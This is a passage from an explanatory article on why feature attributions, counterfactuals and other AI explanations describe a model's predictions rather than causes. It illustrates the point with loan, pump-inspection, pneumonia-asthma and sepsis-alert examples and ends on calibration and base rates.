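# Training operators to interpret AI explanations without mistaking correlation for causation

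## What is an AI explanation, and who has to interpret it?

Explainable AI is a field of computer science that develops methods to show people how an AI model arrived at its output. Many of these methods are meant for decision-support systems, which give a prediction or recommendation and leave the decision to a person. An operator is someone who uses that output at work to make or support a decision. Most operators know their own trade well but know very little about machine learning. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan et al., 2021), a design framework for explanations, mentions doctors, judges and bankers who approve loans.

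An operator who sees a list of the factors behind a prediction has to decide what follows from it. The list describes the model's calculation, but operators often want to know what caused the situation in front of them and how to improve it, and they can easily mistake the list for an answer to those questions.

### Operators at work

Child protection agencies in the United States receive about four million calls a year alleging maltreatment, and social workers have minutes to decide how to respond, according to *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with an algorithmic tool. Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have had a computed risk score to help them since August 2016. On its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* web page, the county describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years, and tells staff to use it alongside their own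 expertise.

*Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a year spent with 19 screeners and supervisors in a Colorado county that was introducing a similar score. A team there spends five to ten minutes on a case, much of it weighing risk factors and protective factors. The model adds a score from 1 to 20 for the likelihood that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. Removal is an official decision and is not the same as abuse. After practicing on real past cases, one team said it didn't understand the score well enough to use it accurately.

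Clinicians work with comparable numbers. A cardiologist may use SCORE-2, a model that estimates a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. The hospital group Asante uses the Deterioration Index from the records company Epic. The index combines 17 variables, such as vital signs, lab values and age, into one score, and nurses get a message when a patient's risk is high.

Some systems give no reasons for their outputs. Software on Copenhagen's emergency line analyses calls and alerts the dispatcher when it detects a probable cardiac arrest. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) reports that the software alone recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, and faster. Yet a randomised trial found no significant difference in how many arrests dispatchers caught with and without the alerts. Dispatchers rarely acted on the alerts as they should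 have. Amann and colleagues suspect that they did not trust the software, perhaps partly because it gave many false alarms and no explanations. Cases like this are a large part of the argument for giving operators explanations.

Operators also make up explanations when they are given none. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed 41 screening meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, covering 207 referrals. Staff who had the tool saw a score and the associated removal rate, but not the factors behind the score. When they disagreed with a score, they supplied their own reason, for instance that the algorithm gave too much weight to a family's history. They changed their decision because of a high score only twice.

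### From past records to a new case

Developers build a predictive model from past cases whose outcomes they know. Each case has features, which are the model's inputs, such as a child's age or number of earlier referrals. A fitting procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions are as close as possible to the known outcomes. In one simple version, the procedure looks for the model *f* that minimizes the sum of (*yᵢ* − *f*(*xᵢ*))² over all cases, where *yᵢ* is the outcome of case *i* and *xᵢ* its features. This sum measures only prediction error, so the fitted model can use any feature that improves its predictions, regardless of why that feature goes with the outcome.

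The developers of the Douglas County tool, for example, applied lasso regression to 460 possible predictors, using records from the Denver area but not from Douglas County itself. Lasso regression produces a weighted sum and sets the weights of unhelpful predictors to zero. The county then applies those fixed weights to the details of each new referral to calculate a score. Eiermann and colleagues report that, at the time of the study, a child with a score of 20 had a 35 percent chance of removal within two years, while a child with a score below 9 had a less than 5 percent chance.

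### One loan applicant, four explanations

Explanations come in many forms, and a small invented example makes it possible to compare four of them. Suppose a bank has fitted a model to its past loans, and the model gives an applicant's risk of default, in percent, as

risk = 5 + 2.5 × (payments missed in the past two years) + 0.25 × (percentage of income that goes to debt) − 1 × (years at current address, counted up to five)

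The bank lends when the predicted risk is 16 percent or less. An applicant has missed two payments, spends 44 percent of her income on debt and moved house a year ago. Her predicted risk is 5 + 5 + 11 − 1 = 20 percent, so the system recommends that the loan officer decline. The average borrower in the bank's records missed 0.4 payments, spent 24 percent of income on debt and scored four years on the address feature, which gives a predicted risk of 8 percent.

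A feature attribution gives each feature a share of the credit for a prediction. The usual method, SHAP, splits the gap between this applicant's prediction and the average one into shares that add up exactly to the gap. Here the gap is 12 points, of which debt accounts for 5, missed payments for 4 and the short time at her address for 3. An officer would probably see these shares as three bars of different lengths.

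A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the model's prediction, usually by enough to alter the recommendation. If the applicant had lived at her address for five years instead of one, her predicted risk would have been 16 percent and the system would have recommended the loan. It would also have recommended the loan if her debt share had been 28 percent. There are usually several such changes, and whoever designs the display chooses which ones the officer sees.

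An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how the prediction for one case changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. This applicant's curve for years at address starts at 21 percent at zero years, falls by one percentage point a year to 16 percent at five years, and then stays flat. A partial dependence plot averages such curves over many cases. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) includes this plot among the displays that clinicians encounter.

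A written rationale gives the reasons in sentences: "The applicant carries heavy debt and has recently missed payments, and her recent move points to unstable circumstances." A person or a language model may have written it. The remark about unstable circumstances doesn't correspond to anything in the formula, which counts years and includes nothing about why people move. Jin and colleagues catalogued twelve forms of explanation for non-technical users but did not include free prose, which language models have since made easy to produce.

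### Three claims that look alike

Take the applicant's short time at her address, which figures in all four explanations. A loan officer could come away with any of these beliefs:

1. The model used this factor. Her recent move raised the predicted risk.
2. This factor goes with the outcome in the data. Among the bank's past borrowers, those who had moved recently defaulted more often.
3. Changing this factor would change the outcome. If she stayed where she is for four more years, she would be more likely to repay.

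A faithful explanation, one that matches what the model did, is direct evidence for the claim about the model. It is weaker evidence for the claim about the data, because a model can ignore a factor that correlates with the outcome when another feature carries the same information. It is hardly evidence at all for the claim about change. For example, people who lose their jobs may tend both to move house and to default. Job loss would then be a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlate although neither causes the other, and staying at the same address would not improve the applicant's ability to repay. Changing the years at an address from one to five in the model's input is certain to lower the predicted risk of default. Staying there for four more years is an intervention, an action in the world, and the model contains no information about its effect. Reading an explanation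 of a prediction as evidence of what would change the outcome is a causal misreading.

Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, built a simulation in which some of the three claims can be true while others are false. They specified the causes of kidney disease in an artificial population, used them to generate 20,000 hospital patients, and trained a model on those patients to predict the disease. The model performed well, ranking a patient with the disease above one without it about 80 percent of the time on 100,000 new cases. They then computed SHAP values and compared them with the causes they had specified. The results for three of the model's four features are instructive.

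| Feature | What the model did with it | Pattern in the hospital data | True effect on kidney disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Used it least of the four | Goes with the disease | Causes it, through high blood pressure |
| Age | Lowered the predicted risk for older patients | Older patients have less of the disease | Raises the risk |
| Insulin prescription | Raised the predicted risk | Strongest association of the four | None |

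Smoking appeared to matter little because the model already had each patient's blood pressure status. Older age appeared to lower the risk of kidney disease because the data held only hospital patients. Both kidney disease and old age put people in hospital, so a young patient there is more likely than an old one to have kidney disease. Insulin looked important because diabetes leads both to insulin prescriptions and to kidney disease, and the model had no feature for diabetes. A doctor who took the SHAP plot as advice would stop the insulin, which would not prevent kidney disease and would probably make the patient worse. The simulation shows that an accurate model can come with a badly misleading explanation, but it cannot show how often anyone would be misled because no clinician took part.

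In interviews, the Colorado screeners asked for explanations of what could change about a child to reduce the risk. Zytek and colleagues point out that a model without causal training cannot supply this. The researchers still built a what-if screen, where users could change a factor and see how the score changed. The screeners worried that people would mistake it for a list of suggested actions. Zytek and colleagues write that such displays made participants more likely to read the explanations as causal, but their evidence is comments and self-ratings. They did not measure causal belief or the accuracy of decisions.

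In the same study, the main screen sorted SHAP contributions under the headings "risk" and "protective" to match the screeners' own vocabulary. One participant saw that missing dates of birth for two parents had produced a large protective bar, and objected that this could hardly be protective. The bar may have described the model accurately, but the heading made it look like an absurd claim about what keeps a child safe.

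Designers can make the same mistake. Jin and colleagues include among the legitimate uses of an explanation a house seller consulting one to increase the value of her property. That works only if the features in the explanation are causes of the price.

### Where the concern came from

Explanations are nearly as old as AI. MYCIN, an early medical expert system, could print the chain of rules that had led to its conclusion. Models fitted to large datasets have no such chain, so researchers developed other methods to explain them. The two that now dominate, LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017), can be applied to almost any predictive model. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reported that work on explainable AI had "exploded recently" in medicine, finance and the military.

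Amann and colleagues warned in 2022 that clinicians "might wrongfully assume causality" when a system explains its predictions. The explanations rest on correlations, some of them accidents of the data, so clinicians still have to work out the causes by clinical reasoning. Carriero and colleagues went further and disputed the word "explanation", arguing that these methods describe a model and, through it, the data behind it, whether the model is simple and transparent or opaque. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) is the harshest of the three. It accepts that attributions may suggest hypotheses to test, but otherwise holds that they can leave users believing they have causal insight when they have none. All three works base their arguments on how the methods operate, and none tested whether clinicians make this error.

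*Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) summarises the ethicist Alex John London's argument that medicine often does well without causal models, relying on associations that careful testing has confirmed. This is a reasonable objection to demanding explanations, and it seems right about the use of a score. A cardiologist can use SCORE-2 to pick out patients who need attention without knowing why each feature predicts disease. But patients usually then ask what to do about their risk, and a validated association is not enough to answer that. If anything, London's argument is a reason to show some operators a well-tested score without a list of factors.

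The National Academies report, which a committee wrote for a unit of the Air Force Research Laboratory, focuses mainly on military teams working under time pressure. Its chapter on explainability defines the term as the ability to give satisfactory, accurate and efficient explanations of an AI system's results. The committee notes that explanations raise trust and can lead to over-reliance even when they give no new information. It also doubts that people can absorb much explanation at busy moments, and would mostly provide it before a decision or in a review afterwards.

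The National Academies committee found plenty of training material for teams of people but none devoted to teams of people and AI. It recommended that people practice with both accurate and inaccurate AI and be taught what they can realistically expect a system to do. It left to further research whether people first need to learn what an AI system is, and from what material. Neither chapter mentions that an operator might mistake an explanation of a prediction for evidence about causes.

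## Why does an explanation of a prediction not show what causes the outcome?

Suppose the loan officer wonders what four more years at the same address would do for the applicant who moved house a year ago. He could look up past borrowers who had spent five years at one address and count how many defaulted. He could type a five into the system in place of the one and read off the new prediction. Or the bank could find some way to keep her at her address for four more years and wait to see whether she repays. These can give three different answers, and statisticians write them differently:

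- *P*(*Y* | *X* = *x*) is the probability of the outcome *Y* among cases in which the feature *X* happens to have the value *x*. This comes from observing.
- *f*(*x*) is the number that the model returns for the input *x*. Editing the input to *x*′ gives *f*(*x*′) and changes nothing outside the computer.
- *P*(*Y* | do(*X* = *x*)) is the probability of the outcome if someone sets *X* to *x*, whatever value it would otherwise have had. This is an intervention. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

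For a yes-or-no outcome such as default, a well-fitted *f*(*x*) comes close to *P*(*Y* | *X* = *x*), where *x* is the full set of features. Changing the applicant's time at her address from one year to five therefore amounts to comparing past borrowers much like her who had been at their address for one year with those who had been there for five. The difference in their default rates equals the effect of staying longer at an address only if the two groups are alike in everything else that affects repayment, and the fitting procedure does nothing to ensure that.

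### How SHAP divides the credit

SHAP builds its attributions from many comparisons of this kind. It uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing out the proceeds of a game among the players:

φⱼ = Σ_S [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of features and φⱼ is feature *j*'s share. The sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *j*, including the empty set, and |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. *v*(*S*) is the prediction when only the features in *S* are known. If *S* is empty, it is the average prediction.

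The second bracket is how much adding feature *j* to the set *S* changes the prediction. That change can depend on which features are in *S*, so the formula averages it over the possible sets, using the first bracket as the weight for each set. If the features are added one at a time in random order, the weight is the probability that exactly the features in *S* come before *j*. With three features, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each of the two single features and 1/3 for the pair.

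The bank's model is a plain sum, so the order makes no difference and each share is a weight times a distance from the average. Debt's share is 0.25 × (44 − 24) = 5 points. Every term in the formula is a prediction from observed data, not the probability of an outcome after someone has acted.

### The inspected pumps

In an invented example, a plant has 200 pumps, 100 worn and 100 sound. Technicians inspected 80 of the worn pumps and 20 of the sound ones. A worn pump has a 30 percent chance of failing within the year, and a sound one has a 5 percent chance. Inspection has no effect on failure. The plant records inspections but not wear, so inspection is the only feature a model can use.

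| | Worn | Sound | Expected failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected | 80 | 20 | 24 + 1 = 25 | 25% |
| Not inspected | 20 | 80 | 6 + 4 = 10 | 10% |
| All pumps | 100 | 100 | 35 | 17.5% |

A model that uses only inspection predicts a 25 percent risk for an inspected pump. With one feature, the Shapley formula has one term, 25 − 17.5, so the display gives inspection an attribution of +7.5 points. The attribution correctly describes the model, and the pattern in the records is real. A manager who thought inspection caused failures would stop the inspections. The plant would then have 200 uninspected pumps, 100 of them still worn, and the expected number of failures would still be 35.

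Wear is the confounder, and a short calculation shows how it gets in. Observing and intervening both average the failure rates of worn and sound pumps, but with different weights:

*P*(*Y* | *X* = *x*) = Σ_w *P*(*Y* | *x*, *w*) *P*(*w* | *x*)

*P*(*Y* | do(*X* = *x*)) = Σ_w *P*(*Y* | *x*, *w*) *P*(*w*)

Among the inspected pumps, 80 percent are worn, so observing an inspection gives 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 5 = 25 percent. Ordering an inspection doesn't make a pump worn, so the calculation for the intervention uses the plant-wide share of worn pumps, 50 percent, and gives 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 5 = 17.5 percent. The same calculation applies to a ban on inspections and also gives 17.5 percent.

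A second plant could have equally worn pumps and careless inspections that damage them, raising the failure rate from 10 to 25 percent. Its records, model and attributions would be the same as the first plant's, yet stopping inspections there would cut the expected failures from 35 to 20. No one can tell the two plants apart from the records and the model alone, whatever method they use.

### Causal about the model

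Attributions can still be causal in a narrower sense. Suppose the first plant starts recording wear and fits a new model, which predicts 30 percent for a worn pump and 5 percent for a sound one, whether or not the pump was inspected. How much credit should inspection get for the prediction about a worn pump that was inspected?

That depends on how *v*(*S*) treats the features missing from *S*. The conditional version averages over cases that share the known values. Most inspected pumps are worn, so knowing only that a pump was inspected moves the prediction to 25 percent, and inspection gets 3.75 points while wear gets 8.75. The marginal version fills in the missing feature from the whole population, regardless of the known values. Inspection then gets nothing and wear gets all 12.5 points. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), the two versions agree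 only when the features are independent.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for the marginal version in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output. To find out what one input does, an investigator should set it and leave the others as they were, which is an intervention on the model. The expected output after that intervention is the marginal average. The conditional average can give credit to an input that the model doesn't use. In their smallest example, the model is *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁, and the two features are always both 0 or both 1. When both are 1, the conditional version gives *x*₂ an attribution of 1/4, although the output depends only on *x*₁.

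They also ran tests on linear models with simulated data and smartphone sensor readings, and the marginal version came closer to the correct shares. But their definition of "correct" in those tests already favors their view. One advantage of the conditional version is that it keeps to combinations of features that occur in the data. Its 3.75 points also reflect the fact that an inspection is a useful warning sign to anyone who can't see the wear.

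Janzing and colleagues' argument is convincing as an account of what the model does, and they are clear that it goes no further. Their notation separates the real feature of an object from the number fed into the model, and *Y* is the system's output, "not a property of the external world". In the inspection-only model, typing "not inspected" causes the output to fall by 15 points, but the pump is as likely to fail as before. The marginal version of SHAP is often called "interventional", so an operator could easily suppose that it shows the effect of interventions in the plant.

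Sarpong and Commey write that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that these assumptions are "rarely stated and even more rarely satisfied". SHAP co-creator Scott Lundberg, Eleanor Dillon and other colleagues give a similar warning in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's documentation. They caution against assuming that tools like SHAP identify what decision makers should manipulate to change an outcome.

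An explanation may not even correctly identify which features affect the model's own prediction. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used SHAP and other methods to rank features inside a neural network, then measured the effects of changing those features directly. In one part of the network, SHAP and two other methods agreed moderately to strongly with one another but poorly with the measured effects. The test covered only one model, one layer and one task, but it is a reason not to treat agreement between attribution methods as confirmation that they are correct.

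### Other routes to the same error

Sometimes the outcome causes the feature that the model uses to predict it, which is called reverse causation. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) uses the example of a system that would have predicted a higher salary for Tom if he had rented a penthouse apartment. Such a system could be quite accurate, because people with high salaries can afford penthouses, but renting one would not raise Tom's salary. Reverse causation is common wherever a model detects a condition from its symptoms.

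A feature can also be a proxy for something that nobody recorded. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) fitted a model to hospital records to predict which patients would return within 30 days. The model gave one patient a 93 percent chance of returning. The six largest contributions to that prediction all came from drugs, including chemotherapy drugs and ondansetron, which treats the nausea that chemotherapy causes. The doses suggested a cancer that wasn't responding to treatment. Withholding the ondansetron would have worsened the patient's nausea without treating the cancer. Caruana and colleagues say that the model is not causal and that experts have to infer the reasons behind it.

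Suppressors are harder to spot, because they can have no connection with the outcome at all. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, against the doctor's orders. The glucose reading is

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates eaten + 40 (if the patient has diabetes) + random variation

and 15 percent of patients have diabetes, whatever they eat. Take two patients who both have a reading of 130. If the first ate 100 units of carbohydrate, breakfast alone would bring the reading to about 125, and the chance of diabetes is well below 1 percent. If the second ate only 10 units, breakfast explains very little of the reading, and the chance is above 99 percent.

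A good model therefore lowers the predicted risk for patients who ate more, so the Shapley values for a large breakfast are negative. Someone who read them causally would wrongly conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. Breakfast is a suppressor, a feature that helps the model by accounting for irrelevant variation in another feature, here the glucose reading. The glucose reading is a collider, a common effect of breakfast and diabetes. Two unrelated causes become correlated when someone compares only cases with the same value of their common effect. In Carriero and colleagues' simulation, the collider was hospital admission.

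A real cause can also disappear from a model. The lasso, the procedure behind the Douglas County score, is a form of regularisation, which shrinks a model's weights to make its predictions more reliable on new cases. When two features carry nearly the same information, the lasso may keep one and set the other's weight to zero, and chance variation in the data can decide which one it keeps. The model could predict well without the dropped feature, but changing that feature might still affect the outcome. Even without regularisation, a cause's effect can be credited to a later step in the same causal chain, as most of smoking's effect was credited to blood pressure in the kidney simulation.

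In *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, Del Giudice (2024) names the general mistake of using a model optimised for prediction to explain a phenomenon without considering how the two aims conflict. He counts careful descriptions of patterns as explanations, as well as causal claims. He points out that a feature can carry more weight in a model merely because people measured it more accurately, so a well-recorded proxy can outrank a badly recorded cause.

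Del Giudice's examples come from published research, so people with statistical training make this mistake too. In one, neuroscientists trained five models to tell male from female brains by the volume of grey matter. The models were right 86 to 90 percent of the time but relied on different brain regions. The neuroscientists took this disagreement as evidence that male and female brain types don't exist. He replies that equally accurate models often rely on different features, so the conclusion doesn't follow, although it may be true. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a mathematical version of the problem, in which no ranking of strongly overlapping features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

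### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known case comes from a mid-1990s project that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, and one of these rules was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, describes how the researchers took this rule to the project's doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia, and hospitals often sent patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care. People with asthma may also notice breathing trouble sooner and seek help earlier. This care worked so well that patients with asthma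 died less often than other patients.

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset, they ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived 86 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for logistic regression. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients. If the rules contained the asthma pattern, the networks must have learned it too, and nobody could see what else they had learned. Logistic regression had also learned the pattern, but people could read and change its weights.

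Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more accurate but still readable model to 14,199 patients from the project. The asthma pattern came back, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to be protective. Patients with no blood urea nitrogen measurement also had a lower predicted risk, apparently because doctors didn't order the test for people who looked healthy. This is the same problem as in the pump inspection example, and a hospital could not make its patients safer by cancelling the blood test. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) reports from the same data that the odds of death were 20 percent lower with a history of asthma, 18 percent lower with chronic lung disease and more than 30 percent lower with a history of chest pain.

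It takes some care to say which causal claim is wrong here. Nobody was proposing to give patients asthma or to take it away. It may even be true that a history of asthma reduced deaths in those hospitals, because it got people into intensive care. The harmful inference is that a patient with asthma needs less care, and it concerns a different action. The doctor has to choose between admitting the patient and sending her home, and so needs to compare

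*P*(death | asthma, do(admit)) with *P*(death | asthma, do(send home)).

The model estimates *P*(death | asthma) under the care that patients with asthma were already getting, so its estimate can't stand in for the probability of death at home. According to Lengerich and colleagues, the dataset covers only inpatients, so it contains nobody whom a doctor sent home. "Asthma lowers risk" doesn't mention an action. An operator who has to add the action, who would take it, which patients it would affect, and what it would replace will notice that the explanation contains nothing about sending patients home.

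*Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) describes the treatment policy as a confounding factor. Strictly speaking, the care was a mediator, because asthma led to the care and the care affected survival. The paper also warns that adding such variables to a model as ordinary features may not be enough, because mediators need different handling from common causes.

The doctors' account of the asthma pattern is a plausible judgement, but nobody tested it by experiment. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients*, a study of severe sepsis, suggests that the account may be incomplete. All of the study's patients were critically ill, yet those with stable asthma died at a lower rate over 28 days (a hazard ratio of 0.65 after adjustment for other differences). However, sepsis is a different illness, and the study reports that an unmeasured confounder with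 a hazard ratio of about 2 could account for the result. Whatever the full reason, neither the asthma pattern nor this study supports sending pneumonia patients with asthma home.

Intensive care records from one US hospital over several decades provide better evidence for the same mechanism. Lengerich and colleagues found that patients in these records with extremely high blood sodium died less often than patients whose sodium was only slightly raised. The most recent records include treatments, and they show that doctors gave more fluids from about the sodium level at which deaths began to fall. A model trained on such data could direct treatment away from the people who benefit from it most. The researchers add that establishing the causal link would require prospective studies.

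Readable models at least allow experts to correct such patterns. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) demonstrates an editing tool on a pneumonia model of this type by setting the effect of asthma to zero, so that patients with asthma get an average risk. The paper calls this edit conservative because their true risk may well be higher. The correction came from medical knowledge, and the data alone would have supported leaving the asthma term unchanged.

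### When a causal reading is justified

The plant could find out what inspections do by tossing a coin to decide whether to inspect each pump. On average, half the pumps in each group would be worn, and about 17.5 percent of each group would fail. Random assignment removes any link between inspection and wear, so *P*(*Y* | *X* = *x*) and *P*(*Y* | do(*X* = *x*)) are equal. The result holds for the action that the experimenters randomised, in cases like the ones they studied. If the plant then trained a model on the experiment's data and added the pump's age and maker as features, only the comparison between inspected and uninspected pumps could be read as causal. The display would still show the bars for age and maker in the same style as the bar for inspection.

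Experiments are often not possible. Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to randomise patients' care. The alternative is a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Someone has to defend the arrows and, even more, the missing arrows, because each missing arrow is a claim that one thing has no direct effect on another. For the pumps, the graph has arrows from wear to inspection and from wear to failure. If that graph is right and the plant has recorded wear, an analyst can compare inspected and uninspected pumps within two separate groups, worn pumps and sound pumps. The failure rate is 30 percent for worn pumps and 5 percent for sound ones, whether or not they were inspected, so the estimated effect of inspection is zero.

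Adjustment is adequate if it covers the common causes and excludes variables that would distort the estimate. Adjusting for a collider creates a false link, as adjusting for the glucose reading did between breakfast and diabetes. Adjusting for a mediator hides part of a real effect. A model with more features is therefore not necessarily safer to interpret causally. The data generally can't show which causal graph is right, so a careful study also reports how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to overturn its result, as the sepsis study did.

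Recent work tries to build the graph into the attribution itself. In an ordinary Shapley value, the features in *S* are values that someone has observed. Martin and Haufe replace them with values that someone has set, so that the contribution of feature *Xⱼ* becomes

E[*Y* | *Xⱼ*, do(*S*)] − E[*Y* | do(*S*)]

where E stands for the expected value. They call the result a causal context Shapley value, or cc-Shapley. Setting the glucose reading, unlike observing it, tells nobody anything about breakfast or diabetes, so the false link between them doesn't arise. Breakfast gets exactly zero credit, and its usefulness now counts towards the glucose reading.

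In a second simulated example, Martin and Haufe predicted diabetes from blood glucose, average blood sugar and body mass index. Ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index look protective, even though diabetes was more common among simulated people with a high index. Using cc-Shapley restored the expected direction. On real protein measurements, where they assumed the causal graph was known, cc-Shapley changed one protein's attribution from mixed or negative to slightly positive. They also tested 3,000 randomly generated linear systems. When the second feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it distorted the apparent importance of the first, but setting its value did not.

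The method needs a causal graph, and it slows down as the number of features grows because it fits separate models for every combination. It also leaves confounding in place, because Martin and Haufe set the surrounding features but only observe the feature under study. For a worn pump that technicians inspected, in a plant that records wear, their formula gives inspection 3.75 points of credit (half of 7.5 plus half of zero), even though inspection has no effect on failure.

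An earlier method, do-Shapley, sets the value of the feature under study as well and gives inspection a score of zero. Martin and Haufe object that it also gives zero to every feature that is only an effect of the outcome, including the glucose reading, which is the best evidence of diabetes. This objection matters to a doctor making a diagnosis, but a manager deciding whether to stop inspections needs a method that gives zero to features that don't affect the outcome.

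Other proposals described as causal also explain the model's output. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) uses a causal graph of the features and requires each attribution to match the feature's causal effect on the prediction. *Null importance* (2026) compares several choices of *v*(*S*) and shows that the meaning of a zero attribution depends entirely on which one the developer picked. An operator who sees "causal" on a display therefore needs to find out whether it refers to the prediction or the outcome, and whether the method sets a feature's value or only observes it.

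## What does an operator need to know about a model and its explanations?

An operator who never mistakes a prediction for a cause can still make a bad decision by misjudging what the model predicts, how often it is right, or what an explanation compares. Epic's sepsis model is a good example because hundreds of US hospitals use it and outside researchers have tested it closely. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. The current version gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts clinicians when the score reaches a threshold their hospital has chosen.

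### What the score refers to

The score is not a probability. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the model on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. Sepsis occurred in 14.5 percent of the stays in which the score reached 25 or more, so a doctor who read 25 as a 25 percent chance would overestimate the risk. A Douglas County screener could make the same mistake with a score of 20 out of 20, which corresponded to a 35 percent chance of removal.

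Operators need to know how the outcome a model predicts was defined. Researchers count a patient as having sepsis if organ function worsens and doctors have also ordered a culture and antibiotics. Epic used much the same definition to develop its model, so the model learned from cases in which somebody already suspected an infection. A low score is therefore not good evidence against an infection that nobody has looked for.

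An operator also needs to know what period a prediction covers. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. Sepsis followed 13 to 26 percent of the scores above the alert threshold at some point in the stay, but only 2 to 4 percent within four hours. A nurse who thinks an alert refers to the next few hours may leave patients who need her more.

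An alert may also give no advance warning. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* examined the first version of the model in two emergency departments during 2023 and found a median warning time of zero minutes. A doctor who waited for the alert before ordering tests would usually have gained nothing from it.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose an outcome occurs in 5 percent of cases, which is its base rate. A model gives an alarm for 80 percent of the cases that have the outcome (its sensitivity) and no alarm for 90 percent of the cases that don't (its specificity). Of 1,000 cases, 50 have the outcome, and the model catches 40 of them. The other 950 cases produce 95 false alarms. That makes 135 alarms, of which 40, or about 30 percent, are right. In general,

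share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

An operator who hears "80 percent sensitivity" and assumes that 80 percent of alarms are right will treat many people who don't need treatment. Ignoring the alarms because most are false would also be a mistake. An alarm means a 30 percent chance of the outcome, six times the base rate, which is a good reason to examine someone but usually not to treat them without an examination. Among the 865 cases with no alarm, 10 have the outcome, or about 1 percent.

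Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The model is right in 895 of the 1,000 cases, while a model that never gave an alarm would be right in 950.

In a clinic where the base rate is 30 percent, the same model gives 240 true alarms and 70 false ones, so 77 percent of its alarms are right. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a review of software that looks for brain bleeds on scans, describes the same effect. About 50 to 61 percent of alerts are right for ordinary emergency patients, and the share is higher in groups where bleeds are more common, such as trauma patients, more than a third of whom have one.

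This varied considerably among the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. Each system had adjusted the sepsis model to its own past patients. The researchers then set each system's threshold so that the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Score needed for an alert | Chance of ranking a sepsis patient above another patient | Alerts that were right |
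|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 82% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 29 | 85% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 90% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 92% | 20% |

The model ranked patients most accurately at MetroHealth, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct there than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. Alert thresholds also differ between hospitals. A nurse who moved from Emory to Michigan and still waited for a score of 37 would miss patients her new colleagues would catch at 14.

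Even at one hospital, the ratio of false to true alerts depends on what the researchers count. Tuttle and colleagues found six false alerts for every true one when they counted each hospital stay once, but 24 when they checked the score every hour and asked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The second figure is closer to what someone who receives the alerts experiences. It helps explain why nurses can find a supplier's figures implausible even when their hospital's managers think they look good.

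### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match what happens. Among cases with a predicted risk of 20 percent, about 20 percent should have the outcome:

*P*(*Y* = 1 | *f*(*x*) = *p*) = *p*

A model can rank cases well and still be badly calibrated. If a recession raises the default rate by half for every kind of borrower, a loan applicant with a predicted risk of 12 percent now has a real risk of 18 percent. A bank with a limit of 16 percent would still lend to her because it sees only the predicted risk. The model ranks applicants as well as before, so a measure of ranking would not reveal the problem.

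Operators often have no way to look up whether a model is calibrated. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, a 2026 review of 50 studies, found that most did not assess calibration. Without that information, an operator can use the model to decide which case to look at first, but shouldn't compare its percentages with a fixed limit.

### Blind spots and changed conditions

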